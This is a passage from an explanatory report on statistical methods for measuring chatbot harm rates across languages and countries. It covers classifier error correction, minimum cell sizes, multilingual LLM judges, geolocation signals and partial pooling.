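Suppose that 0.15% is the raw share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, and that its sensitivity is 90%. If the specificity is 99.99%, the true share is about 0.156%, or 1.24 million of 800 million users. If the specificity is 99.9%, the true share is 0.056%, or about 445,000 users. Reviewers would need to check thousands of harmless cases to tell these two specificities apart, since 10,000 such cases would produce about one false flag at 99.99% and ten at 99.9%. Missed cases make the flagged share lower than the true share. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 50%, the true share would be 0.30%.

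OpenAI's post has no breakdown by age, language or country, so the overall figure of 0.15% could hide a group at much higher risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports test scores on deliberately difficult cases and has no such breakdown either.

The technology newsletter Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made these harms less common. But in August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, multiplying it by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. This assumes the share stayed the same as ChatGPT gained users and OpenAI replaced its models.

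OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in October 2026, found that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The Geo News article gives no rate of suicidal planning or other distress among teenagers.

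### Messages, conversations or users

OpenAI's table has different rates for users and messages because a user counts as flagged after one flagged message, even if the rest of their messages are harmless. Whether a report counts users or messages can also change which group appears worse off.

Two hypothetical groups have 100 users each. In group A, every user has ten conversations of ten messages, and ten of them each have one harmful message in one conversation. In group B, 98 users have ten conversations each, none of them harmful. The other two are heavy users who each have 60 conversations, 40 of them harmful. Each of these harmful conversations has 50 messages, ten of them harmful, and every other conversation in group B has ten messages.

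| Unit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one harmful conversation | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Harmful conversations | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 80 of 1,100 (7.3%) |
| Harmful messages | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 800 of 14,200 (5.6%) |

Group A has five times as many affected users, but group B has much higher rates of harmful conversations and messages, all of which come from two users. An operator that reported only the conversation rate might conclude that harm was widespread in group B. If it reported only the user rate, it might overlook two people in serious trouble.

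Counting users is usually the best starting point for comparing groups, because each person counts once. Counting conversations is better for measuring how often the chatbot handles a situation badly, and a conversation gives a classifier enough context to judge an ambiguous message. Individual messages are useful for finding where a conversation went wrong, but a question such as "how many would it take?" may be impossible to classify alone. Some harms, such as growing emotional dependence, may become visible only across many conversations with the same user.

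User rates depend on the time period measured. If 0.15% of a stable set of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

People who write more also have more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and its errors are independent. Someone who writes ten messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week, while someone who writes 100 has about a 1% chance. If teenagers wrote ten times as much as adults, they would appear to be at much higher risk even if the true rates were equal. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing users with similar levels of activity or by examining the same number of messages from each user.

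An operator's sampling method has a similar effect. To compare languages, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and then kept each conversation only once, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. To check safety classifiers, they sampled conversations directly, so length didn't affect the chance of inclusion. Under both methods, someone with 100 conversations has far more influence on the result than someone with one.

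### Minimum cell sizes and small groups

A cell is one entry in a table of results, such as the number of self-harm conversations in one country in one month. If a cell has fewer users or conversations than the minimum cell size, the operator does not report it. Without a minimum, a table might reveal that one user in a small town discussed suicide last month, and a neighbour might guess who it was. The minimum should apply to users as well as conversations, as it does in Clio, because one person can produce a hundred conversations.

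The rule also hides harm in small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a privacy study of Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cut-off. Suppose an operator publishes a monthly figure only if it covers at least 50 affected users. Of 400,000 users who write in English, 2,000 (0.5%) suffer some harm. Of 500 who write in Icelandic, 20 (4%) do. The report includes the English figure but omits the Icelandic one, although the Icelandic rate is eight times as high. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the English rate would produce only two or three cases among 500 people.

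Counting rarer harms requires much larger groups. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a country would need more than 33,000 weekly users for the expected number of cases to reach 50. Splitting the results further by age band would require even more users.

The operator could apply the minimum to the size of the group instead of the number of cases. It would then publish the Icelandic figure, because that group has 500 members, but it would also publish a figure of one case in a group of 60. Hiding a single cell may not protect it. If the operator publishes a total of 2,020 cases and 2,000 of them are in English, anyone can work out the missing number. Cohen and colleagues also warn that dropping small clusters is weak protection on its own.

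Combining several months of data can bring a small group above the minimum. Three months would give 60 Icelandic cases if they all involved different people, but a problem that began in January might not appear in the figures until April. Combining Icelandic with other languages would be faster, though a low rate of harm among the other speakers could hide the problem.

A third option is to let a few employees see the small cells. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum sizes and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe using these runs to find spammers, resellers and other rule-breakers. An operator could look for small groups of users who are being harmed in the same way, but those users would lose the protection that minimum cell sizes are meant to give them.

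## Comparing harms across languages

The language of a conversation is visible in its text, so an operator can compare harm rates by language without inferring anything about the user. The comparison can still mislead if the operator puts conversations in the wrong language group, if users ask about different things in different languages, or if the harm classifier is more accurate in some languages than others.

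### Running the comparison

The operator first identifies the language of each user's messages. Software can do this automatically, but a Spanish speaker may paste in an English contract and ask for a summary, or write only "ok" and a line of code. The operator should therefore leave out pasted text where possible and label a conversation "unknown" if too little remains. Related languages are also easy to confuse. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that translation software frequently mixed up Cantonese and Mandarin in a test of chatbots by national AI safety institutes.

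Small labelling errors matter most for languages with few users. In the Icelandic example from the previous section, if the software mislabels one in a thousand of the 400,000 English users as Icelandic, it adds 400 people to the 500 real Icelandic users, and the apparent Icelandic rate falls from 4% to about 2.4%.

Each reply needs its own language label, separate from the question's. Vij and colleagues found replies in mixed languages for every language they tested except English and French. One model, asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, answered in incoherent Telugu, then switched to English and described an American actress.

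Many people mix languages, for example by using Hindi and English in the same sentence. Assigning each of their conversations to one language would hide any trouble the model has with mixing. Instead, the operator could assign a conversation to a language only if at least 80% of the user's words are in it, and calculate a separate harm rate for mixed conversations. If a user switches languages partway through, the language they used just before the harmful reply matters most, because someone who gets a dangerous answer in Tamil and continues in English might otherwise count as an English user.

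English conversations also include many people writing in a second language. Chatbots may give worse answers to those whose English is weak, but establishing this takes a controlled test. A phone set to Hindi is a rough sign that someone writing in English is using a second language, so the operator can report these conversations separately.

The operator then has to match topics. Suppose 5% of English conversations and 20% of Portuguese ones are about health. In both languages, 2% of health conversations and 0.1% of other conversations contain a harmful answer. The overall harm rate is about 0.2% in English and 0.48% in Portuguese, although the chatbot is equally safe in both languages on every topic. To remove this effect, the operator calculates the harm rate for each topic and then averages the rates using the same mix of topics for both languages. The unadjusted rate is still worth reporting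 because it shows how much harm each group encounters.

A final step is to separate how often a dangerous situation arises from how well the chatbot handles it. Suppose that suicidal thoughts appear in 0.30% of Korean conversations and 0.15% of English ones, and that the chatbot offers a suitable crisis line in 60% of the Korean cases and 90% of the English ones. Then 0.12% of Korean conversations and 0.015% of English ones involve a suicidal user who gets no suitable crisis line, an eightfold difference. The higher rate of suicidal thoughts in Korean conversations accounts for a factor of two, and the chatbot's worse answers account for a factor of four. The operator can fix the answers directly. To offer the right crisis line, it also needs to know the user's country, since a helpline in Portugal is of little use to someone in Brazil.

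### Measured gaps between languages

The safety institutes' test, which Singapore led, covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered up to 699 prompts in each language. Human annotators judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not say which was which. Rates in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it.

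These totals are a poor guide to ordinary use. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were deliberate attempts to override the model's instructions, and the models did worst on those. Most of the others concerned crime, privacy or copyright, so the test provides little evidence about health advice or emotional support. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy prompts, its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Annotators found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often replies were unacceptable. But the Cantonese test had only 148 prompts, so it could easily miss a modest gap. With that few prompts, a rate of 85% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

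The annotators also noticed differences that an acceptability rate does not capture. When the models refused a request in Farsi, they explained why or suggested a lawful alternative, as they did in English, but the supporting information was worse. Invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for replies that were hard to classify as acceptable or unacceptable. A harm classifier needs a similar label, because a meaningless reply to a question about an overdose may contain no harmful sentence and still leave the user without help.

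Cultural context can change which answer is right. The Canadian team translated its prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law. Annotators also found that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat "no" would seem impolite. A classifier designed to detect English-style refusals could miss these indirect ones.

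Developers publish system cards that describe their tests of new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but pools the results. In the consumer app, the model refused 0.47% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If each language had the same number of prompts, that average could come from a refusal rate of 3.3% in Hindi and zero in the other six languages.

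The pooled result for suicide and self-harm is more informative because, in the app, the model gave a harmless reply to every single-message request that suggested a risk. No language therefore had a measurable problem on that test. But a harmless reply can still be unhelpful. The app's instructions direct people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation, and Anthropic does not report how often users writing in Korean or Hindi receive a local number instead.

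Anthropic also reports a score of 67.1% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and average scores on knowledge tests in up to 44 languages. Neither result shows whether wrong medical answers are more common in some languages than in others. But language coverage has grown since the previous year. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company ran that model's abridged single-message safety tests only in English.

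XLingEval, a 2024 evaluation framework, compared models' answers to health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and found marked differences in how correct, consistent and verifiable they were. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are evidence that such gaps can occur, but they don't measure current gaps.

### How a weak classifier hides a gap

An operator measures these gaps with a harm classifier, which may be worse in some languages. In the invented example below, the classifier has a specificity of 99.8% in both languages but catches far fewer harmful conversations in one.

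| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful conversations flagged, as a share of all conversations | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, as a share of all conversations | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Total flagged | 1.10% | 1.20% |

Harm is twice as common in the second language, but the flagged rates are almost the same. An operator that looked only at flags would probably conclude there was no gap in harm.

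The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, recovers the true rates if the operator knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each language:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from the previous section's equation for the flagged share, which simplifies to (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Subtracting (1 − specificity) from the flagged share and dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) leaves the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade text.

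With unrounded flagged rates, the calculation for English is (0.01098 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.00898 / 0.898, or 1%. For the other language it is (0.01196 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.00996 / 0.498, or 2%. The operator has to measure sensitivity separately in each language, because using the English figure of 90% for both would give 1.1% for the second language and still hide almost all of the gap.

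Differences in specificity can create a gap in measured harm rates between languages when the true rates are the same. If both languages had a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, but specificity was 99.8% in English and 98.8% in the other language, the classifier would flag 1.1% of English conversations and 2.1% of conversations in the other language.

### How consistently models judge different languages

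Many harm classifiers are language models with instructions to grade a text, which researchers call judges. In the safety institutes' test, Vij and colleagues compared one judge's labels with those of human annotators. The two disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
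| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The amount of training text available in a language does not explain this pattern well. Japanese had the highest rate, while Kiswahili, for which much less text exists, was at 5% or below. Prompts that tried to override the models' instructions caused more disagreements than any other category in every non-English language where the institutes used them, so the rates might be lower for everyday conversations.

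A disagreement rate also does not show whether the judge missed harmful replies or flagged acceptable ones. Suppose that 20% of replies are unacceptable and the judge disagrees with humans on 10% of all replies. The judge may have missed half of the unacceptable replies and reported a rate of 10%, or it may have wrongly flagged one in eight of the acceptable replies and reported 30%. Vij and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was a missed harm, where the judge accepted a reply because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information. If this happens more often in one language, the judge's sensitivity will be lower in that language.

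Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models, used as judges, gave the same verdict when only the language changed. The material was in up to 25 languages and covered tasks such as question answering and summarising. Consistency averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. It was particularly poor in languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor training on many languages reliably improved it. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than grades from 1 to 5, which favours yes-or-no harm labels when an operator compares languages.

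A kappa of 0.3 may exaggerate how much the judges' verdicts differ between languages. Fu and Liu showed the judges only correct reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". When nearly every verdict is the same, agreement by chance is very high and a few errors reduce kappa sharply. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14, which corresponds to the same verdict in about 96% of comparisons between two languages. Fu and Liu also tested only whether judges reject good answers, so their results don't show how many bad answers the judges would miss, which an operator needs to know to estimate sensitivity.

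*When Languages Disagree* (2026) found similar inconsistency on six other datasets, with kappas from about 0.20 to 0.55 for an unmodified judge. The judge's accuracy ranged from 49% to 74%, so many of its verdicts were also wrong. The datasets contained reasoning and knowledge questions, and a judge might do better or worse at recognising harm.

*IndicSafe* (2026) is closer to harm monitoring. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 chatbot answers in South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusals or ambiguous, and the researchers compared their labels with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, averaged 0.63 across languages, which is fairly good agreement. Many disagreements concerned borderline answers. However, an average can hide poor labelling by GPT-4o in one language.

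*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for multilingual work and found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and mostly relied on a single model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, in a later joint exercise, the safety institutes used two judges and translated the grading instructions into the language of each task. Disagreements between two judges can direct human reviewers to difficult cases, but both judges may make the same mistakes.

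### How many labelled examples the correction needs

Native speakers need to label harmful conversations in each language to estimate the classifier's sensitivity, the share of them it flags, and harmless conversations to estimate its specificity, the share of them it leaves unflagged. In the invented example, about 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless conversations per language would be enough. With flagged rates from 100,000 conversations in each language, the corrected estimates would be about 1% ± 0.2 points for English and 2% ± 0.5 points for the other language, so the gap would be clear. Measuring smaller gaps or rarer harms would take more labels.

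Estimating specificity requires the larger sample because harmless conversations are so common. If specificity is 99.8% and reviewers check only 200 harmless examples, they will most likely see no false flags, and the corrected rate for the second language would be 2.4%. One false flag would lower it to 1.4%, two would lower it to 0.4%, and three would make it negative.

Published studies have had this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 70 positive and 94 negative examples and estimated specificity at 96.8%. At that specificity, any flagged rate below 3.2% gives a corrected rate of zero, including the rates for both languages in the example above. The same study applied its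 error rates to a type of comparison missing from the labelled set, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". Using English error rates for Telugu requires a similar assumption.

Margins of error can also be too narrow. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated the correction for antibody tests. When the true rate was 1% and specificity was 99%, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 90% or 91% of the time.

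If 2% of conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 random ones to find 200 harmful examples. Taking examples from the classifier's own flags would be quicker, but it would leave out every case the classifier missed and make its sensitivity look perfect. Translating known harmful conversations avoids reading so many private ones, though translations may be easier to classify than what people actually write.

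A more direct method is to label some flagged and some unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 200 flagged and 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations in the second language, and find that 84% of the flagged ones and 1% of the unflagged ones are harmful. The true rate is then 1.2% × 84% + 98.8% × 1%, or about 2%, with a margin of roughly 0.4 points. This requires no search for harmful examples, but the operator has to repeat it for each new estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that sensitivity and specificity can be reused when the chatbot changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, however. If a new version adds more warnings to its harmful replies, a judge that tends to classify replies with warnings as harmless will miss more of them.

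The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%. With a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 95%, the formula divides by 0.05, so it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 20. The correction also cannot help when the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's automated agents and flagged none in one batch. A flagged rate of zero in a small language may therefore mean only that the classifier does not work in that language.

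*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for harm to pregnant women in police crash reports. The rate of this harm was near one in a thousand, so to keep false flags from outnumbering real cases, the paper applied the correction only within a subset of reports where such cases were far more common. An operator could similarly select conversations that mention self-harm and correct the rate among those. But the filter would miss people who describe their distress in words it does not include, and a filter translated from English may miss more of them in other languages.

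### What language cannot show

A language label does not reveal a person's ethnicity, nationality or migration status. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, most of them in southern and south-eastern China, with communities in Southeast Asia, North America, Western Europe and Australia. A Cantonese conversation could come from a Hong Kong resident, a recent immigrant to Canada, someone learning the language or a Canadian whose grandparents emigrated.

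Members of one group may also write in several languages. If a chatbot gave recent immigrants in Germany harmful advice about residence permits, some of the affected conversations would be in Arabic or Ukrainian and others in German or English, so the harm rate in each language might rise only slightly. Even if the rate were high in Arabic conversations, the operator would need other information before attributing it to immigrants or to any ethnic group.

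## Comparing harms across countries

A user's country affects which emergency number works, which laws apply and sometimes which version of a product is available, so harm can differ between countries that share a language. An operator can usually identify the country without learning a more precise location. Comparing harm across countries is harder, because most countries supply few conversations and people in different countries use chatbots for different things.

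### Signals that indicate a country

| Signal | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address, reduced to a country | Where the connection appears to reach the internet | A VPN, which routes traffic through another server, hides the real location, and a phone roaming abroad often keeps an address from its home operator |
| Locale | The language and region in the device's settings | Many people keep a default such as English (United States), emigrants may keep settings from home, and a shared tablet has one setting for the whole family |
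| Time zone | The region to which the device's clock belongs | An offset from universal time can fit many countries, as Nigeria and Germany share one in winter |
| Billing country | Where the payer's card or billing address is registered | Free users have none, and an employer or a relative abroad may be paying |
| App-store region | The country of the store account that installed the app | People may keep an old account after moving, and browser users have none |

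Network addresses are fairly reliable for identifying which country a user is in. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four databases that match addresses to places, using 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. The test was easier because the researchers had first removed addresses that appeared in several places. Many of those addresses probably belonged to VPNs or shared mobile connections.

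The remaining errors tended to cluster. For example, two of the databases placed 167 observations from Fiji, all from satellite connections, in the United States. A chatbot operator using either database could count many of its Fijian users as American, which would barely change the American total. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) cites two studies from 2011 in which databases also assigned too many addresses to the United States.

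VPNs add another source of error, since some providers advertise servers in countries where they have none. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) checked 221 VPN connections for a browser experiment and found that 48 (21.7%) exited in a different country from the one advertised.

When signals of a user's country disagree, which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone who needs an ambulance needs the number for the place they are in now, so the network address and time zone matter more than the locale and app-store region, which may show where the person used to live. If the network address and time zone conflict, the person may be roaming or using a VPN, which usually doesn't change the device's clock. In an emergency, the chatbot should ask which country they are in.

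A majority vote among the signals is unreliable because the signals are not independent. For example, a person who sets up a phone in Manila and then moves to Dubai may keep the same locale and store account. If the time zone were missing, those two signals would outvote a correct network address.

For statistics, the operator can assign conversations to countries by network address and put those with conflicting signals in a separate "uncertain" group. Suppose a country has 20 harmful conversations among 20,000 with consistent signals, and 10 more among 2,000 uncertain ones. Its harm rate is 0.10% without the uncertain group and 0.14% with it. If a conclusion depends on which figure is used, the operator doesn't yet know enough to draw it. Software can look up the country when a conversation starts and store only that, so the operator doesn't need to keep the full address.

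### What country-level usage data measures

Anthropic's Economic Index is a detailed analysis of chatbot use by country. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* for September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covers one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, sampled over about a week in August. The researchers assigned each conversation to a country by its IP address and left out traffic from VPNs and hosting services.

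The main measure divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel scored 7, meaning its share of conversations was seven times its share of that population, while India scored 0.27. Charts of individual countries included only those with at least 200 sampled conversations. To protect privacy, every published cell had to include at least 15 conversations and five accounts. There are no figures for countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude or for the Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. Some territories had conversations but no score because population data was missing.

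The index measures use, not harm. Appel and colleagues sampled only conversations that had not been flagged as possible safety violations, so the data leaves out many of the conversations most relevant to monitoring harm. Excluding VPN traffic may also remove people who use a VPN because their government blocks or watches the service.

Later editions also focus on use. For example, El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports that emotional support made up 1.6% of conversations in Uruguay, but this figure does not show how often Claude handled those conversations badly. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how successful Claude is and released country breakdowns. The success measure comes closer to capturing outcomes, although a dangerous answer could count as a success if the user got what they asked for.

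OpenAI and Microsoft also publish country-level usage data. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of how exposed national economies are to AI, had enough data to analyse Claude usage for 114 countries, OpenAI's rankings for 88 and Microsoft's adoption rates for 106.

Published reports on harm are often not organised by country. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress are global. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers seven categories, including fraud, surveillance and cyber operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). The misuse report describes cases the company disrupted, mostly people using Claude to harm others. Even a complete list of such cases by country would not give a harm rate, because it would depend on where investigators had looked and would not include the number of ordinary conversations.

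### Why small countries produce extreme rates

A sample of 200 conversations may be enough to estimate how often people ask for help with code, but not how often they suffer a rare harm. At a harm rate of 0.10%, an operator would need 20,000 conversations to expect 20 cases. That is 2% of Anthropic's sample of one million conversations, and Brazil, the country with the third-highest use, supplied only 3.7%.

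Even 20 cases leave a wide margin of error. If 20 of 20,000 conversations are harmful, the rate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. Another country with 30 cases in 20,000 has a rate of 0.15%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 cases in 200,000 conversations, the rate would still be 0.10%, but the interval would narrow to about 0.09% to 0.11%.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the 20 harmful conversations came from four users with five each, the operator would have only four independent cases, and the interval would be roughly 0.03% to 0.26%.

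Ranking many countries makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 countries each have 20,000 conversations and the same true harm rate of 0.10%. By chance alone, the top-ranked country would typically have about 32 cases and the bottom-ranked country about 10, so the first would appear three times as dangerous as the second.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces these chance differences by pulling each country's rate towards the average for its region, and it pulls hardest where there is least data:

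pooled rate = w × country's rate + (1 − w) × regional average

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of conversations from the country, and k depends on how much the true rates differ between countries. In a common model for counts, k is the regional average divided by the variance of the true rates. If the average is 0.10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points, k is 0.001 / 0.00025², or 16,000. A country with 16,000 conversations would get a pooled rate halfway between its own rate and the regional average.

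Suppose a small country has four harmful conversations in 1,000, a rate of 0.40%. Its weight w is about 0.06, so the pooled rate is 0.12%. This lower estimate is probably sensible, because a country of this size would have four or more cases about one time in 50 at the regional rate. An operator that monitors 100 such countries should expect about two of them to have that many cases, even if every country has the regional rate.

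Suppose another country has 16 harmful conversations in 4,000. Its raw rate is also 0.40%, and with a weight of 0.2 its pooled rate is 0.16%. But at the regional rate, 16 or more cases would occur by chance in about one in 200,000 samples of this size. Something is almost certainly wrong in that country, such as a faulty translation of the crisis message, yet on a chart of pooled rates it would look only slightly worse than its neighbours.

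The formula hides the outlier because it relies on countries in a region being similar, which a local fault makes untrue. The operator should therefore compare each country's raw count with the number expected at the regional rate and investigate large excesses, whatever the pooled rate is. It could also use a model that allows for occasional extreme countries and so moves their estimates less toward the regional rate. The choice of region matters too, since Portugal has more in common with Brazil than with Spain when the fault is in the Portuguese version of an app.

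### Separating country from topic, language and version

Countries differ in what people ask about. In May 2026, coursework made up 51.5% of Claude conversations in Tunisia but 16.5% worldwide, according to THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays*.

The topic adjustment described for languages, which statisticians call standardisation, works for countries too. In the invented example below, each country has 100,000 conversations.

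| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework conversations | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful coursework conversations | 30 (0.05%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Other conversations | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmful other conversations | 120 (0.30%) | 180 (0.20%) |
| Crude harm rate | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Standardised rate, with 20% coursework | 0.25% | 0.16% |

Country B has the higher crude rate, but country A has the higher rate in both kinds of conversation. If coursework made up 20% of conversations in both countries, A would have the higher overall rate, at 0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 0.30%, or 0.25%, compared with 0.2 × 0.02% + 0.8 × 0.20%, or about 0.16%, for B.

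B's coursework rate is based on only two cases, and counts this small become common once the operator also splits conversations by language and product version. The operator can handle small counts better by applying the overall harm rate for each kind of conversation to a country's mix of conversations, then comparing the resulting expected number of harms with the actual number. Using A and B together as the reference, A has 150 harms compared with about 120 expected, a ratio of 1.25. B has 182 compared with about 212 expected, a ratio of 0.86.

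Appel and colleagues used a similar adjustment to study how often people hand whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them with it. They calculated how much delegation to expect from each country's mix of tasks, then compared that with the actual level. People in countries with less use per person still delegated more, so the mix of tasks did not explain the whole difference.

To separate the effects of country and language, the operator needs languages that several countries share and countries that use several languages. For example, it can compare Portuguese conversations in Brazil and Portugal on the same topic and product version. But almost all Japanese conversations come from Japan, and the few from elsewhere probably come from unusual users, so no calculation can reliably separate a Japanese-language problem from one specific to Japan. Any comparison across languages also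 needs the classifier corrections described in the previous section.

Adjusting for product version needs more care because it can hide real harm. If people in one country mostly use an older model that gives worse medical advice, the adjustment removes the gap between countries even though those people do receive worse advice. The operator should therefore report the unadjusted rate as well.

The countries' data should also cover the same dates. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026, June edition of the index). Weekends fall on different days in different countries, so a sample should cover whole weeks. School holidays matter too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February, and Anthropic (2026, March edition) attributes part of the fall to winter breaks in some countries.

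### Harms that exist only locally

Some answers are harmful only because of where the user is. In 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and colleagues tested 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, with messages from an imaginary suicidal user, as Scienceline reported. Most gave emergency numbers for the United States. Even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half gave the right number, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Someone in Poland, Germany or India might therefore call a number that doesn't work, Science in Poland noted. Because most of the chatbots were specialist apps and all may have changed since, the results do not show how today's large chatbots perform.

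Legal advice can fail in the same way. Someone in New York may generally record their own phone call without telling the other person, but in Germany this can be a crime. Telling a citizen that voting is optional is correct in Britain, but an Australian who followed that advice could be fined.

A global list of harms is likely to miss these cases because nothing in the text looks wrong. A harm classifier that checks whether a reply to a suicidal user includes a crisis line would pass a reply that gives an American number to someone in Warsaw. Clustering may not find the problem either, since few people in a small country will have the same conversation in a given week. In Appel and colleagues' analysis, a cluster of requests needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts to appear.

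To detect such errors, the operator needs a list of facts for each country, preferably from people who live there, and a record of the user's country for each conversation. Ordinary software can check phone numbers by comparing every number in a reply with the approved ones for that country. Checking legal and electoral advice requires a classifier with access to the local rules. The lists also go out of date. PsyPost reports that in tests led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, ChatGPT consistently gave an old suicide hotline number instead of the current 988.

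Small services can avoid some of this work by giving each country its own entry point. JEM, a chatbot about eating disorders described in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, had separate web pages for Australian and Canadian users, each with the appropriate emergency contacts. It required no login, so users could remain anonymous.

### Minorities within a country

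A country's average harm rate reveals very little about minorities within it. If the average is 0.10% and a minority writes 2% of the conversations, the minority's rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. It would be 5% if every harmful conversation were theirs.

A country's average harm rate may not even represent the majority. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for over half of Claude use in India, and 45.2% of tasks there relate to software occupations, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). A low harm rate for India could mostly reflect programmers in large cities. A harmful answer to a farmer in Bihar who asks about pesticide poisoning would barely change it.

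Comparing averages across countries does not show which groups within them are harmed. If countries with more migrants had higher harm rates, the extra harm might fall on migrants, on everyone else or on both. Drawing conclusions about individuals from such group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

Splitting a country into regions would help only where a minority is geographically concentrated and the location data is accurate. Nabi and colleagues found that locations were wrong by more than 100 kilometres for 53–61% of observations in Asia and 66–72% in Africa, compared with 9–20% in Europe. On mobile networks, the median error was around 200 kilometres. Regional comparisons would therefore be least reliable in many of the countries where people mainly use phones.

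Combining country with language can narrow the group further. A high harm rate in Kurdish conversations from Turkey would be a reason to check the chatbot's Kurdish answers and the services it recommends in Turkey. But the rate among all Kurds in Turkey could differ, because many of them write in Turkish.

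## Estimating a gap from inferred group membership

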